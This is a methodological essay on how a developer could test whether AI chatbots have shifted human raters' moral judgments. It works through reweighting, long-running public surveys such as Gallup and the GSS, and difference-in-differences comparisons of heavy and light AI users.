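Researchers still use the old answers as the human standard for new models. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared 21 models with the 2015 vignette ratings and found that more capable models tended to differ more from them. The human sample excluded everyone over 40 and balanced liberals, moderates and conservatives by design, although Kirgis describes it as nationally representative. The ratings were also ten years old. If people's judgments have moved toward the models' judgments since 2015, the current gap is smaller than the one he measured. Kirgis recommends combining several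 human samples.

### Correcting for a different pool

Suppose that raters under 30 approve of an act 70% of the time and older raters 50%, in both the old dataset and the new one. Under-30s made up 30% of the old pool and make up 60% of the new one. Average approval is then

old pool: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%

new pool: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

Approval has risen by six points, and all of it is composition change.

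If both datasets include ages, the developer can remove the rise by reweighting, which means counting some raters' answers more heavily than others so that the new pool has the old pool's mix of ages. Each rater's weight is their group's old share divided by its new share. That is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, for a rater under 30, and 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, for an older one. Among 1,000 new raters, 420 of the 600 younger ones and 200 of the 400 older ones approve, so the weighted average is

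(420 × 0.5 + 200 × 1.75) ÷ (600 × 0.5 + 400 × 1.75) = 560 ÷ 1,000 = 56%.

Weighting the raters removes the six-point difference but makes the average less precise, because each older rater now counts three and a half times as much as each younger one. The 1,000 raters give an average about as precise as 727 equally weighted raters would.

Reweighting can correct only for traits that the old dataset recorded. Suppose religious raters approve 40% of the time and others 70%, whatever their age, and the religious share of the pool falls from 50% to 30%. Approval rises from 55% to 61%. If the mix of ages stayed the same, reweighting by age changes nothing, and the developer sees a six-point rise that looks like raters changing their minds. Asking today's raters about religion would reveal the current 30% share, but the developer can't recover the earlier 50% share if nobody asked the earlier raters.

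Older datasets often lack public information about their raters. Scruples gives only a tally of votes for each story. The public version of Social Chemistry 101 has no demographic data on its raters, although *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses their gender, age and income, obtained from the dataset's creators. Even recorded traits may not help much. The text of the Social Chemistry paper says that younger workers chose more favorable labels, but its table shows no significant effect of age. Demographics also explained little of the gap in moral concern for AI between Prolific users and the national panels.

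A developer should also avoid reweighting raters by any trait that AI may have changed. If chatbots made some raters less religious and therefore more approving, reweighting the new sample to match the old share of religious raters would remove part of the effect the developer is trying to detect.

### Asking the same question in the same way

A new study can easily reuse an item's wording, but the instructions, pay and platform also affect the answers. *Metrology for AI* (2019), which treats a rating task as a measuring instrument, argues that changing the guidelines creates a new instrument. Forbes and colleagues kept revising their instructions as questions came in and sent workers feedback after each batch, so there is no single original version to copy. Lourie and colleagues screened workers partly by how well they agreed with one another. A developer that skips this screening will have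 raters who seem more divided than the old ones, but repeating it will select people who fit today's consensus.

Pay and platform can differ between datasets even when the dilemmas are the same, as with the Moral Machine. For *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), researchers paid 2,086 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to judge 28 dilemmas built with the Moral Machine website's design tool. Five were attention checks that offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone, and the researchers excluded workers who chose to kill everyone more than once. Visitors to the website came out of curiosity and judged 13 dilemmas each. The paid workers are probably a better baseline for a developer with paid raters, even though there were far more visitors.

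Using the original platform again does not restore the original conditions either. Three of the datasets used Mechanical Turk, where recent studies have found many chatbot-written answers. Moving to Prolific would reduce that problem but bring in different people. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) concluded that changes in the rater population made it impossible to recreate the original conditions of a word-similarity test nearly twenty years old.

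That test, called WordSim, has nothing to do with morality, but it also shows how the meaning of an item can change. Raters scored 353 pairs of words for similarity from 0 to 10. *Metrology for AI* repeated the test on Mechanical Turk with the original guidelines. The pair "situation" and "conclusion" scored 4.81 the first time and 4.80 the second, but "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994, had since died, and the association had faded. The raters' idea of similarity had not changed. Inter-rater agreement was 0.59 both times, so a developer who checked only agreement would have missed the shift.

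Moral items can age in the same way. In one vignette, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are, and in another, a man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party. How wrong these acts seem may depend on who is in office and what the parties stand for that year. A developer could drop such items before looking at the new answers, since dropping them afterward would make it easy to keep only the expected results.

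The vignettes also offer a partial check on how raters use the scale. Some describe odd but harmless acts, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. If today's raters score these higher as well, they may be using the whole scale more harshly. The check can't detect more lenient scoring, because the harmless acts averaged 0.2 out of 4 in 2015 and could hardly go lower.

### Items that everyone has seen

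All five datasets have been discussed or reused in later research, and some papers print the questions and answers together. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) lists vignettes beside their 2015 ratings. An experienced rater may have seen the items in earlier studies, and a chatbot's training data may include them.

Chatbot-written answers could hide a real shift in raters' judgments if the chatbot has learned the old results. Suppose 50% of raters approved of an act in the old dataset, and 60% of today's raters would approve if they answered by themselves. If 20% of the new answers come from a chatbot that approves half the time, measured approval is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. The measured shift is then 8 percentage points instead of 10.

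To check whether familiarity with the old items affects raters' answers, a developer can write close variants with different names and incidental details, then randomly assign each rater to the original or the variant. Similar answers to both would suggest that familiarity matters little. The variants cannot replace the originals, because nobody answered the variants before 2022.

### Two points do not show a break

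Even a perfect match of people, wording and platform would leave the developer with two numbers. Suppose 50% of raters approved of the man who cancels on his friend in 2018, and 58% of comparable raters do in 2026. At least three histories fit:

| History | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 | 2026 if the trend before 2022 had continued | Change since 2022 relative to that trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 50% | 54% | 58% | 58% | 0 points |
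| No change until 2022, then a rise | 50% | 50% | 58% | 50% | +8 points |
| Rise until 2022, then no change | 50% | 58% | 58% | 66% | −8 points |

In the third history, chatbots may have kept approval lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it is higher than in 2018. Two measurements cannot distinguish these cases, and adding raters would only make the 50% and 58% estimates more precise.

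Some trends in moral judgment probably predate chatbots. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, studied dilemmas in which harming one person saves several. When they asked the same people again after eight years, they found no overall change. But a newer sample approved of the sacrifice more than an earlier sample of the same age. They attribute this difference to younger generations being more utilitarian.

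If that trend has continued, a developer who compared 30-year-olds in 2015 with 30-year-olds in 2026 would find a rise that had started without chatbots. Reweighting by age would not remove it, because the two groups are the same age but belong to different generations. The developer could easily mistake the rise for the influence of a chatbot that reasons about consequences.

One more measurement from just before ChatGPT's release would distinguish between the three histories, but the datasets in the table rarely include one. Even with that measurement, a change in the trend in 2022 could still have a cause other than ChatGPT. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) could find only a few experiments that had repeated a data collection for AI, and they urge researchers to make repetition routine. Until developers have repeated measurements of their own raters, they have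 to estimate the earlier trend from long-running public surveys.

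## Comparing raters with long-running public surveys

Several surveys have asked the public the same moral questions for decades. They show which way opinion was moving before chatbots and how fast it usually moves, but their participants are not raters.

### The main series

Gallup, a US polling company, has asked Americans every May since 2001 whether they consider various behaviors morally acceptable or morally wrong. The list now has 20 items, including divorce, gambling and the death penalty. For the latest poll, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone between May 1 and 17 and put each item to about 750 of them, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points.

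The General Social Survey (GSS) covers many more topics. The research organization NORC has run it since 1972, usually every two years since 1994. The latest main wave was in 2024. According to the GSS's *What's New in 2024*, 1,065 of the participants also answered a follow-up survey between August and October 2025.

Outside the United States, the main sources are the World Values Survey and the European Values Survey, which have questioned national samples every few years since the 1980s. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) combined them with a third international program to track 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They warn that estimates for a single society are very noisy, because some societies have only two measurements. A developer whose raters live in such a country can learn roughly what people there think, but often not how fast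 their views were changing.

### How fast moral opinion moves

Most public opinion moves slowly. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, measured the trend in 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had tracked for at least ten years. The median attitude moved by 0.24 percentage points a year, and 95% moved by less than 0.97. Support for same-sex marriage, one of the fastest to change, rose by 1.76 points a year. If approval of the man who cancels on his friend rose from 50% to 58% in four years, that would be two points a year, faster than the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

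But these are averages over long periods, and opinion sometimes changes quickly. The share of GSS participants who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Rosenfeld links the drop to Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, in which Clinton promised to support gay rights.

Public opinion can also reverse direction. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations in the United States?* (2026) finds that Americans became more conservative on abortion in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, and more conservative again around the turn of the century, before drifting back. A sudden shift or reversal in raters' judgments is therefore not by itself a sign of AI influence.

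### Changed minds and new generations

Average opinion can change because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the two for the GSS question about same-sex relations. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each person's answer from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth, then calculated:

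change within generations = effect of one survey year × number of years

change from generational replacement = effect of one birth year × rise in the average birth year

Suppose approval rises by 0.3 points per survey year among people born in the same year, and is 0.5 points higher for each later birth year. If the average birth year rises by eight over a decade, change within generations contributes three points and the replacement of older generations by younger ones contributes four.

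Between 1973 and 2018, the share of Americans who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% to 58.3%. Change within generations contributed 27.2 percentage points, and the replacement of older generations by younger ones contributed 17.4. (These don't add up exactly to the total increase because the model assumes straight-line trends.) From 1973 to 1991, replacement added 4.8 points while change within generations subtracted 4.6, so opinion looked almost static. From 2002 to 2018, change within generations added 21 points and replacement added 8.2.

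People changing their minds accounted for an unusually large part of the shift in opinion on this issue. Support for legal marijuana has also grown rapidly in recent years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that growth mainly to generational replacement. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024), which covers several countries, finds that most opinions barely change.

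These figures give a rough limit on how much generational replacement can explain. Even on same-sex relations, it contributed only about half a point a year after 2002, or two points over four years. An eight-point shift in the general public over four years would have to come mostly from something else. This limit does not apply to a rater pool, which can turn over much faster than a population.

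### Why age, period and cohort cannot be fully separated

Researchers distinguish three influences on opinion. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect comes from current events and affects everyone at once, and a cohort effect comes from growing up at a particular time. Widespread AI influence would be a period effect. But as Vaisey (2023) points out in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, researchers must estimate all three effects from only two independent pieces of information, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

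Suppose a survey finds that each generation's approval stays level over time, and that at any moment approval is half a point higher for each year younger people are. Perhaps everyone keeps the views they grew up with, and each new generation is more lenient. Or perhaps people become half a point stricter with every year of age, while events make everyone half a point more lenient every year, so the two effects cancel within each generation. Both explanations would produce the same survey results, but only in the second are events changing adults' views, and AI could be one of the causes.

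Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge that their method does not solve this problem. Their figure for replacement mixes cohort and age effects, and their figure for change within generations mixes period and age effects.

Long-running surveys are better for detecting sudden changes than for explaining gradual trends, because sudden changes are easier to interpret. If approval jumped by five points in every generation between one survey and the next, for example, steady ageing could not be the reason.

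### A reversal after ChatGPT

The share of Americans who told Gallup they consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in May 2022, then fell to 64% in May 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two polls, in November 2022. Gallup also asks whether the law should recognize same-sex marriages.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
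|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 67% | 63% | 66% | 69% | 71% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 67% | 63% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 71% | 69% | 68% | 65% |

Chance may account for part of the seven-point drop. If each poll had a margin of error of four points, two polls could easily differ by up to 5.7 points by chance. The 2022 figure was also the highest on record, so some regression to the mean was likely. The average fell by less than four points, from 67.2% for 2018 to 2022 to 63.5% since then. Still, four low readings in a row suggest that the long rise has stopped.

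The drop was concentrated among Republicans. Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. Say Same-Sex Relations Morally Acceptable* (2023) reports that their acceptance fell from 56% to 41% in a single year. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 35%, 21 points lower than in 2022. Over the same four years, acceptance fell by eight points among independents and hardly changed among Democrats.

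Commentators have offered political explanations. In 2023, Gallup noted that Republicans increasingly identified as conservative on social issues. In 2026, it observed that the decline had come as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programs. Baptist News reported in 2024 that people who study the data blame a renewed right-wing campaign against LGBTQ people. These explanations rely on timing and party differences, which don't amount to a test. But a campaign by conservative leaders would explain why Republicans' views changed most, while an AI explanation would also need a reason why chatbots affected Republicans so much more than Democrats.

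Responses to the marriage question also fit poorly with an immediate effect of ChatGPT. Support was still 71% in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and fell only later. Downey (2023) found that disapproval of homosexuality was still declining in the most recent GSS data, but those data ended before Gallup's 2023 poll, so they help little with the timing.

A newer Gallup report, *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, found that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviors fell by six to nine points between 2025 and 2026: birth control, gambling, having a baby outside marriage, sex between teenagers and cloning animals. Independents became 14 points less accepting of divorce, while Republicans became 12 points more accepting of it. Democrats became 11 points less accepting of changing one's gender. Neither a conservative campaign nor AI obviously explains this pattern.

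The drop in 2023 is evidence of AI influence only if it was less likely to happen without AI. Given the political campaign, it might well have happened anyway, so it is very weak evidence.

### When the survey method changes

A new way of interviewing people can also produce a break. NORC conducted nearly all GSS interviews face to face until 2018. Because of the pandemic, it moved the 2021 survey mainly to the web, and since 2022 it has combined web, face-to-face and telephone interviews. It now advises researchers to warn readers that changes since 2021 may result from the new methods.

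In the General Social Survey, the unweighted share of respondents who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" was about 57% in 2018, 62% in 2021 and 61% in 2022. Some of the rise after 2018 may have come from people answering on a screen instead of to an interviewer. A developer who doesn't adjust for this could overestimate the trend before ChatGPT and then mistake a return to normal for an effect of AI.

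*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares answers to 143 attitude questions in 2022 and 2024 with the averages from 2016 to 2018. Face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to the old averages on 70% of the questions, and web answers on 30%. The difference remained after adjustment for demographics. People may be franker without an interviewer present, so the difference doesn't mean the web answers are less honest. They may even be the better comparison for a developer, because raters also answer on a screen.

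In both years, NORC randomly assigned people to receive either the web or the face-to-face option first. Comparing these two groups gives a cleaner estimate of the method's effect than comparing people by the option they eventually chose.

Another problem with web surveys is that people can ask a chatbot for an answer. The studies of paid online workers suggest that this is rare for simple choices, but the rate may differ for the GSS, whose participants have different motives. Gallup's telephone interviews leave much less opportunity for this, so a shift that appeared only among web respondents would be a reason to suspect copied answers or some other effect of the survey method.

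### Projecting the trend past 2022

To decide whether opinion has departed from its earlier path, a developer must estimate where that path led. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, compared three ways of doing so:

- assume that opinion stays where it is
- continue the past trend
- predict the trend from the arguments on each side

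The third method relies on a theory about which arguments persuade people. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. The theory predicts that an opinion will spread if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. The researchers measured this support by asking people to tick which arguments justify each side.

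They then tested how well each method would have predicted opinion on 63 moral questions in the 2018 GSS. Taking the square root of the mean squared errors gives the typical error in percentage points:

| Forecast made | No change | Past trend continues | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years ahead | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 years ahead | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 8 years ahead | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The argument method correctly predicted the direction of changes from 2018 to 2020 about two-thirds of the time. It needs no earlier data, so a developer could apply it to a scenario that no survey has covered. But chatbots may repeat arguments that people already use. If they speed up a change that was coming anyway, it will still go in the direction forecast.

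The researchers converted each share y to log(y/(1 − y)), extended the trend on that scale, and converted the result back to a percentage, which keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. For Gallup's question on gay or lesbian relations, 40% in 2001 becomes −0.41 and 71% in 2022 becomes 0.90, a rise of about 0.062 a year. Four more years at that rate gives 1.14 in 2026, which converts back to 76%.

If the typical four-year error of 4.3 points applies, the forecast's 95% range is about 8.4 points either way, or 67% to 84%. The actual figure for 2026 was 62%, well below that range. Starting from the 2018–2022 average instead of the 2022 peak lowers the forecast only to 75%. Gallup's earlier wording, which in some years referred to "homosexual behavior", may have exaggerated the trend.

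By contrast, the no-change forecast for 2026 is 71%, with a range of about 62% to 80%, and the actual figure falls just inside that range. Whether the series departed from its past pattern therefore depends on whether the long rise would have continued, which nobody can observe.

### Adding the raters

The comparison requires a question that raters and the public have both answered in the same words, and such questions are hard to find. Gallup asks whether gambling is acceptable in general, while a rater might judge whether a chatbot should help a man hide his betting from his wife. The major survey series also do not include questions about cancelling on a friend. Developers can add survey questions to their raters' work now, but few are likely to have done so in 2022.

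Suppose a developer asks its raters a question from a long-running public survey. In 2022, 54% of the public and 60% of the raters approved of some act, and public approval had been rising by half a percentage point a year. If raters follow the same trend, the developer should expect 62% of them to approve in 2026, but 68% do.

The six-point excess is within the range expected from forecasting and sampling error. The typical forecasting error is 4.3 points, and with 1,000 raters in each year, sampling adds an error of about 2.2 points to their change. Together, these give a 95% range of about 9.5 points either side of 62%, which includes 68%. As with a panel, averaging over many questions would narrow the range.

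If the 2026 survey is available, the developer can use the public's actual change instead of a forecast. Suppose public approval rose by two points, to 56%, and the raters' approval rose by eight. The difference-in-differences is then six points. If the public polls have margins of four and five points, the margin on this difference is about 7.7 points, so the interval still includes zero, though a larger survey would narrow it.

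### What a match or a gap can mean

With a projection, a new public survey and new ratings, the developer could see any of four patterns:

| Public since 2022 | Raters since 2022 | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its earlier trend | Follow it too | No large influence, or influences that cancel out |
| Follows its earlier trend | Depart from it | AI exposure at work, copied answers, new instructions or different raters |
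| Departs from its earlier trend | Depart in the same way | A political event, or AI influence on everyone |
| Departs from its earlier trend | Still follow it | An event that affected few raters, or AI influence that offset it |

A match between raters' and the public's judgments does not rule out AI influence on the raters. Chatbot use and spillover affect the public too, and if AI shifted both groups equally, it would not create a difference between them.

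A gap does not establish AI influence either. Since 2022, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has fallen by 9 points in the public as a whole, by 21 among Republicans, by 8 among independents and by almost nothing among Democrats. Imagine a rater pool that is 50% Democrats, 40% independents and 10% Republicans. If each group of raters changed exactly as the same group did in the public, the pool's acceptance would fall by

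0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 21 = 5.3 points.

The decline would seem nearly four points smaller among the raters than among the public, entirely because of the pool's political makeup. A developer might mistakenly credit the raters' exposure to chatbots.

The developer could avoid this mistake by reweighting the public survey to match its raters' politics, but results for small groups are erratic. Between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 polls, acceptance fell from 68% to 55% among people with household incomes of $50,000 to $100,000 and rose from 69% to 75% among people with higher incomes. Much of that change is probably noise. Reweighting also doesn't remove the effect of the public's own exposure to AI. To detect an influence that has reached both raters and the public, the developer has to compare people who differ in how much they use AI.

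## Comparing raters who use AI a lot with raters who use it little

A developer can divide its own raters by how much they use AI, ask everyone the same moral questions at intervals, and check whether the groups' answers diverge over time. The raters who use AI least form a low-exposure panel, whose answers suggest how the other raters' answers would have changed if they had used little AI. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for professional raters. The evidence on who uses AI comes mostly from the US public, and the best model for the method comes from research on social media.

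### Difference-in-differences

Suppose heavy users' approval of the man who cancels on his friend rises from 50% to 58% between 2022 and 2026, while light users' approval rises from 46% to 51%. The groups differ by seven points in 2026, but they already differed by four in 2022. Difference-in-differences removes the old gap by comparing the changes:

(58 − 50) − (51 − 46) = 8 − 5 = 3 points.

This is AI's effect on the heavy users only if two assumptions hold. One is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The other is that AI did not affect the light users. If either assumption is wrong, the developer has to correct the estimate:

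effect on heavy users = estimate + effect on light users − extra organic change among heavy users

| What happened | Effect on light users | Extra organic change among heavy users | True effect on heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Spillover raised light users' approval | +2 | 0 | 5 |
| Heavy users would have moved further anyway | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| Both of these happened | +2 | +2 | 3 |
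| Light users reacted against AI | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The recorded answers would be the same in every case, so adding raters would not show which one is true.

With spillover, three points is still a reasonable estimate of what heavy use adds to light use in a society full of AI.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale used to measure change. Suppose light users had gone from 10% to 13%. An equal change in percentage points would take heavy users from 50% to 53%, so the estimated AI effect would be five points. An equal change in log-odds, the scale that Strimling and colleagues used for their forecasts, would take heavy users to about 57%, so the estimated effect would be less than one point. The choice of scale matters little when the groups start close together, as they do at 50% and 46%, so a developer should prefer questions on which the two groups initially agreed.

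### Who uses AI

Heavy and light users differ in many ways besides AI use. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents twice over a year for *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*. Men, younger adults, graduates, people with higher incomes, people in analytical jobs and people who lean Democratic were more likely to use language models. So were people with above-average cognitive ability, internet literacy and openness to experience. The gaps did not seem to be shrinking, and many seemed to be growing.

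Other surveys complicate that last finding. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who had used a chatbot rose from 39% to 50% among men and from 28% to 47% among women, although men still use chatbots more regularly. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report Wave Two* compared two surveys four months apart and found the biggest gains in AI adoption among less educated groups. A developer therefore can't assume that today's heavy users resemble those of two years ago.

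Stable differences between the groups don't bias the comparison, because subtracting the earlier answers removes them. But a trait that affects how people's judgments change can bias it if the trait is also related to AI use. For example, raters who are more open to experience may be quicker both to try chatbots and to revise their moral views for any reason. The comparison would then attribute to AI changes that new books or new friends produced. Few developers are likely to have measured openness, so most could not adjust for it.

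Politics can bias this comparison in the same way that it can bias a developer's comparison of raters with the public. Suppose that AI has no effect and that raters' acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has followed Gallup's party trends since 2022, falling 21 points among Republicans and not at all among Democrats. If 60% of heavy users and 50% of light users are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans, acceptance falls by 8.4 points among heavy users and 10.5 among light users. The comparison would wrongly suggest that AI raised acceptance by about two points.

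Adjusting for education and work may remove much of this political imbalance. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found, using a Gallup panel of US workers, that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, and it reversed after also adjusting for occupation and industry. Democrats use AI more at work largely because more of them have degrees and work in jobs that suit it. Comparing heavy and light users with similar education and jobs therefore removes most of the bias if the two groups have a similar mix of parties. Recording raters' politics and adjusting for it directly would be safer, since the study did not cover private use.

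### Who asks AI for moral advice

The results differ when heavy use means asking a chatbot about right and wrong. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025. People who prayed or attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were modest, at 0.31 and 0.33, and correspond to about a tenth of the variation in advice-seeking. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. All participants came from Prolific, so they resemble raters more than a sample of the general public would.

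The main explanation seems to be that religious people ask for moral advice more in general. Zheng and colleagues also measured how often participants consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious. Considered alone, this habit statistically accounted for 81% of the link in the first study and 66% in the second. The data are correlational and were collected at a single time, so they can't establish that religion creates the habit. The habit is still a problem for a developer, because a rater who asks a chatbot whether she may break a promise has probably asked other people too, and any change in her view may have come from them.

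The bias could also make the estimate of AI's effect too low. Religious teaching may keep some raters' judgments steady while other raters' judgments shift. If the heavy-use group has a larger share of religious raters, its judgments would then shift less than the light-use group's for reasons unrelated to AI.

The expected biases depend on how "heavy use" is defined. A group defined by using AI at work would contain more graduates, and a group defined by asking AI for moral advice would contain more religious people. If both definitions gave similar estimates, selection would be less likely to explain them, because the same bias would have to arise in two differently selected groups.

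### People who refuse AI

Some light users are not interested in chatbots, and others avoid them on principle. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) asked non-users about five reasons for not using them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, privacy for 54% and doubts about accuracy for 45%. The list did not include ethical objections, so the results don't show how common those are.

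Other sources show that some people object to AI on ethical grounds. Researchers at Brigham Young University asked people about times they chose not to use generative AI, and doubts about whether it was ethical were among the main concerns. Georgia Tech describes "AI veganism", abstaining from AI for reasons like those vegans give for avoiding animal products, and mentions Cambridge University students who refused to use AI partly because of the water used to cool the computers. The Washington Post's *The people who refuse to use AI* (2025) quotes a 16-year-old who considers learning to do her own work part of growing up.

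People who avoid AI on principle could distort a low-exposure panel out of proportion to their numbers. Someone who avoids AI because she values doing her own work may judge shortcuts harshly, and may grow harsher as she watches classmates hand in chatbot essays. AI would then have changed her moral judgment even though she never used it, and in the opposite direction from its effect on users. A difference-in-differences estimate would add her reaction to the apparent effect on heavy users.

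A developer can ask raters who use AI little why they don't use it more, then run the comparison with and without those who object to AI on moral grounds. It should ask at the start of the study, because raters who become stricter later may also start to say that their earlier low use was a matter of principle.

### Measuring exposure

Surveys are the cheapest way to sort raters, but the answers depend on how the question defines AI use. The Gallup survey that Bloom and Makridis used defined AI as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs. A respondent who took that literally could count a spelling checker. Pew asks about chatbots and gives examples, which is clearer but misses AI built into other software. Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* notes that people may use language models inside everyday apps without knowing it.

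Usage logs don't rely on raters to remember how they used AI. The ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues obtained from Prolific workers could, in principle, show whether a rater asks about spreadsheets or about her marriage. But logs from one chatbot don't cover a rater's use of other chatbots, and raters who value their privacy may refuse to share their histories.

Browsing records cover many sites. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2.5 million page visits by 900 US adults in March 2025. It found that 13% of them visited the website of an AI tool, while 58% made at least one search that produced an AI-written summary. Many people who look like non-users in such records therefore had AI text on their screens, though the data do not show whether they read it.

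The 13% is probably too low for chatbot use, because the records left out apps, could miss work computers, and covered just one month. In a Pew survey the previous August, a third of adults said they had used a chatbot at some point.

More recent survey data also show that people who don't use chatbots read AI text. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 60% of US adults said they read AI search summaries, another 10% were unsure, and 49% used chatbots. Even if every chatbot user read the summaries, 11% of adults would have to be reading them without using chatbots, which is more than a fifth of non-users.

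A rating company can also count how many model outputs each rater has read at work and leave those who have read the most out of the low-exposure panel.

Sorting raters wrongly makes the groups more alike and shrinks the estimate. If the errors are unrelated to how people's judgments change, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of "heavy" users who are light − share of "light" users who are heavy).

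If 10% of one group and 20% of the other were misclassified, a true effect of five points would look like 3.5. The errors may do more harm than this, because raters who fear dismissal for using AI have a reason to call themselves light users, and they may also be the ones who copy answers from chatbots. The low-exposure panel would then contain some of the data most influenced by AI in the whole pool.

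### Choosing the groups before the event

*Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026), a study of Twitter, shows how to keep people from sorting themselves into comparison groups in response to the change being studied. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the platform in October 2022, and conservative posts became more prominent under his ownership. The study tested whether this moved users to the right, using 145 questions on social and political issues from Pew's repeated surveys of a panel of 8,362 people between January 2020 and September 2024.

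The researchers defined the exposed group as people who had used Twitter daily in May 2021, well before the purchase, and kept everyone in their original group even if their Twitter use later changed. The most liberal users were the most likely to leave after the purchase, and conservatives were the most likely to join, so regrouping people by their latest habits would have made Twitter's users seem to move right even if nobody had changed their mind.

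After the purchase, the original daily users' answers became 0.036 standard deviations more conservative relative to everyone else's. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, this is a shift of about 1.8 percentage points. Even with more than two million answers, the 95% range is roughly 0.5 to 3 points. If AI's effect on raters is about as large, a typical rater pool would be too small to detect it on a single question.

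Regrouping would mislead a developer too. Suppose 1,000 heavy users approve 50% of the time and 500 light users approve 65% of the time. If the light users start using AI heavily and the developer moves them into the heavy group, that group's approval rate rises to 55% even though nobody has changed their mind. It is common for light users to become heavy users. Makridis (2026) found in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* that frequent users grew from under 10% to over 27% of US employees between 2023 and early 2026, and that since 2024 most of this growth had come from occasional users becoming frequent ones.

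Keeping the original groups weakens the comparison over time, because some light users become heavy users. If 90% of the original heavy users and 40% of the original light users were heavy users by 2026, the groups' shares of heavy users would differ by only 50 percentage points. Dividing a three-point estimate by 0.5 would then imply an effect of about six points. Trials use the same correction for non-compliance, but here it also requires parallel trends.

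The method also suits Twitter better than AI, because Twitter already had daily users when their feeds changed, whereas nobody used ChatGPT before its release. A developer that recorded AI use in 2023 can study only what happened afterward. It could instead sort raters by their 2022 occupation, using scores like those in Bloom and Makridis's study, which estimate how many of a job's tasks a language model could help with. But those scores measure the opportunity to use AI, and many people in high-scoring jobs don't use it. Moral opinion may also change at different rates in different occupations, such as accounting and roofing, for reasons unrelated to AI.

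### Testing the comparison

Earlier rounds of answers are the most direct check on parallel trends. If the groups were already moving apart before AI, they would probably have kept moving apart without it. Serlin and Yorgason found no clear sign that Twitter users had been moving right before the purchase. Their simplest analysis showed some evidence of movement to the left, but this disappeared when they compared people of the same age group, gender, race, education and party.

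Even if the check finds no divergence between the groups before the exposure, there may still be one large enough to distort the estimate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters in each group and two rounds from before the exposure, and 13% of raters change their answer between rounds for no lasting reason. On a single question, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' changes would be about 3.2 percentage points. The developer would detect a two-point divergence only about a quarter of the time, but a divergence that size could turn a true effect of one point into an estimate of three. Averaging over many questions makes the check more useful.

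Placebo groups test whether people who resemble the exposed group changed without being exposed. Serlin and Yorgason looked at people who used other social networks but did not use Twitter daily, and found small changes that were nearly all statistically insignificant. They also used demographic data to predict who would use Twitter daily, and found that people who fitted the profile but did not use it daily had not moved to the right politically. A developer could look for raters who rarely use AI but have the age, education and job of a typical heavy user. If their judgments shifted as much as the heavy users' did, AI use probably did not cause the shift.

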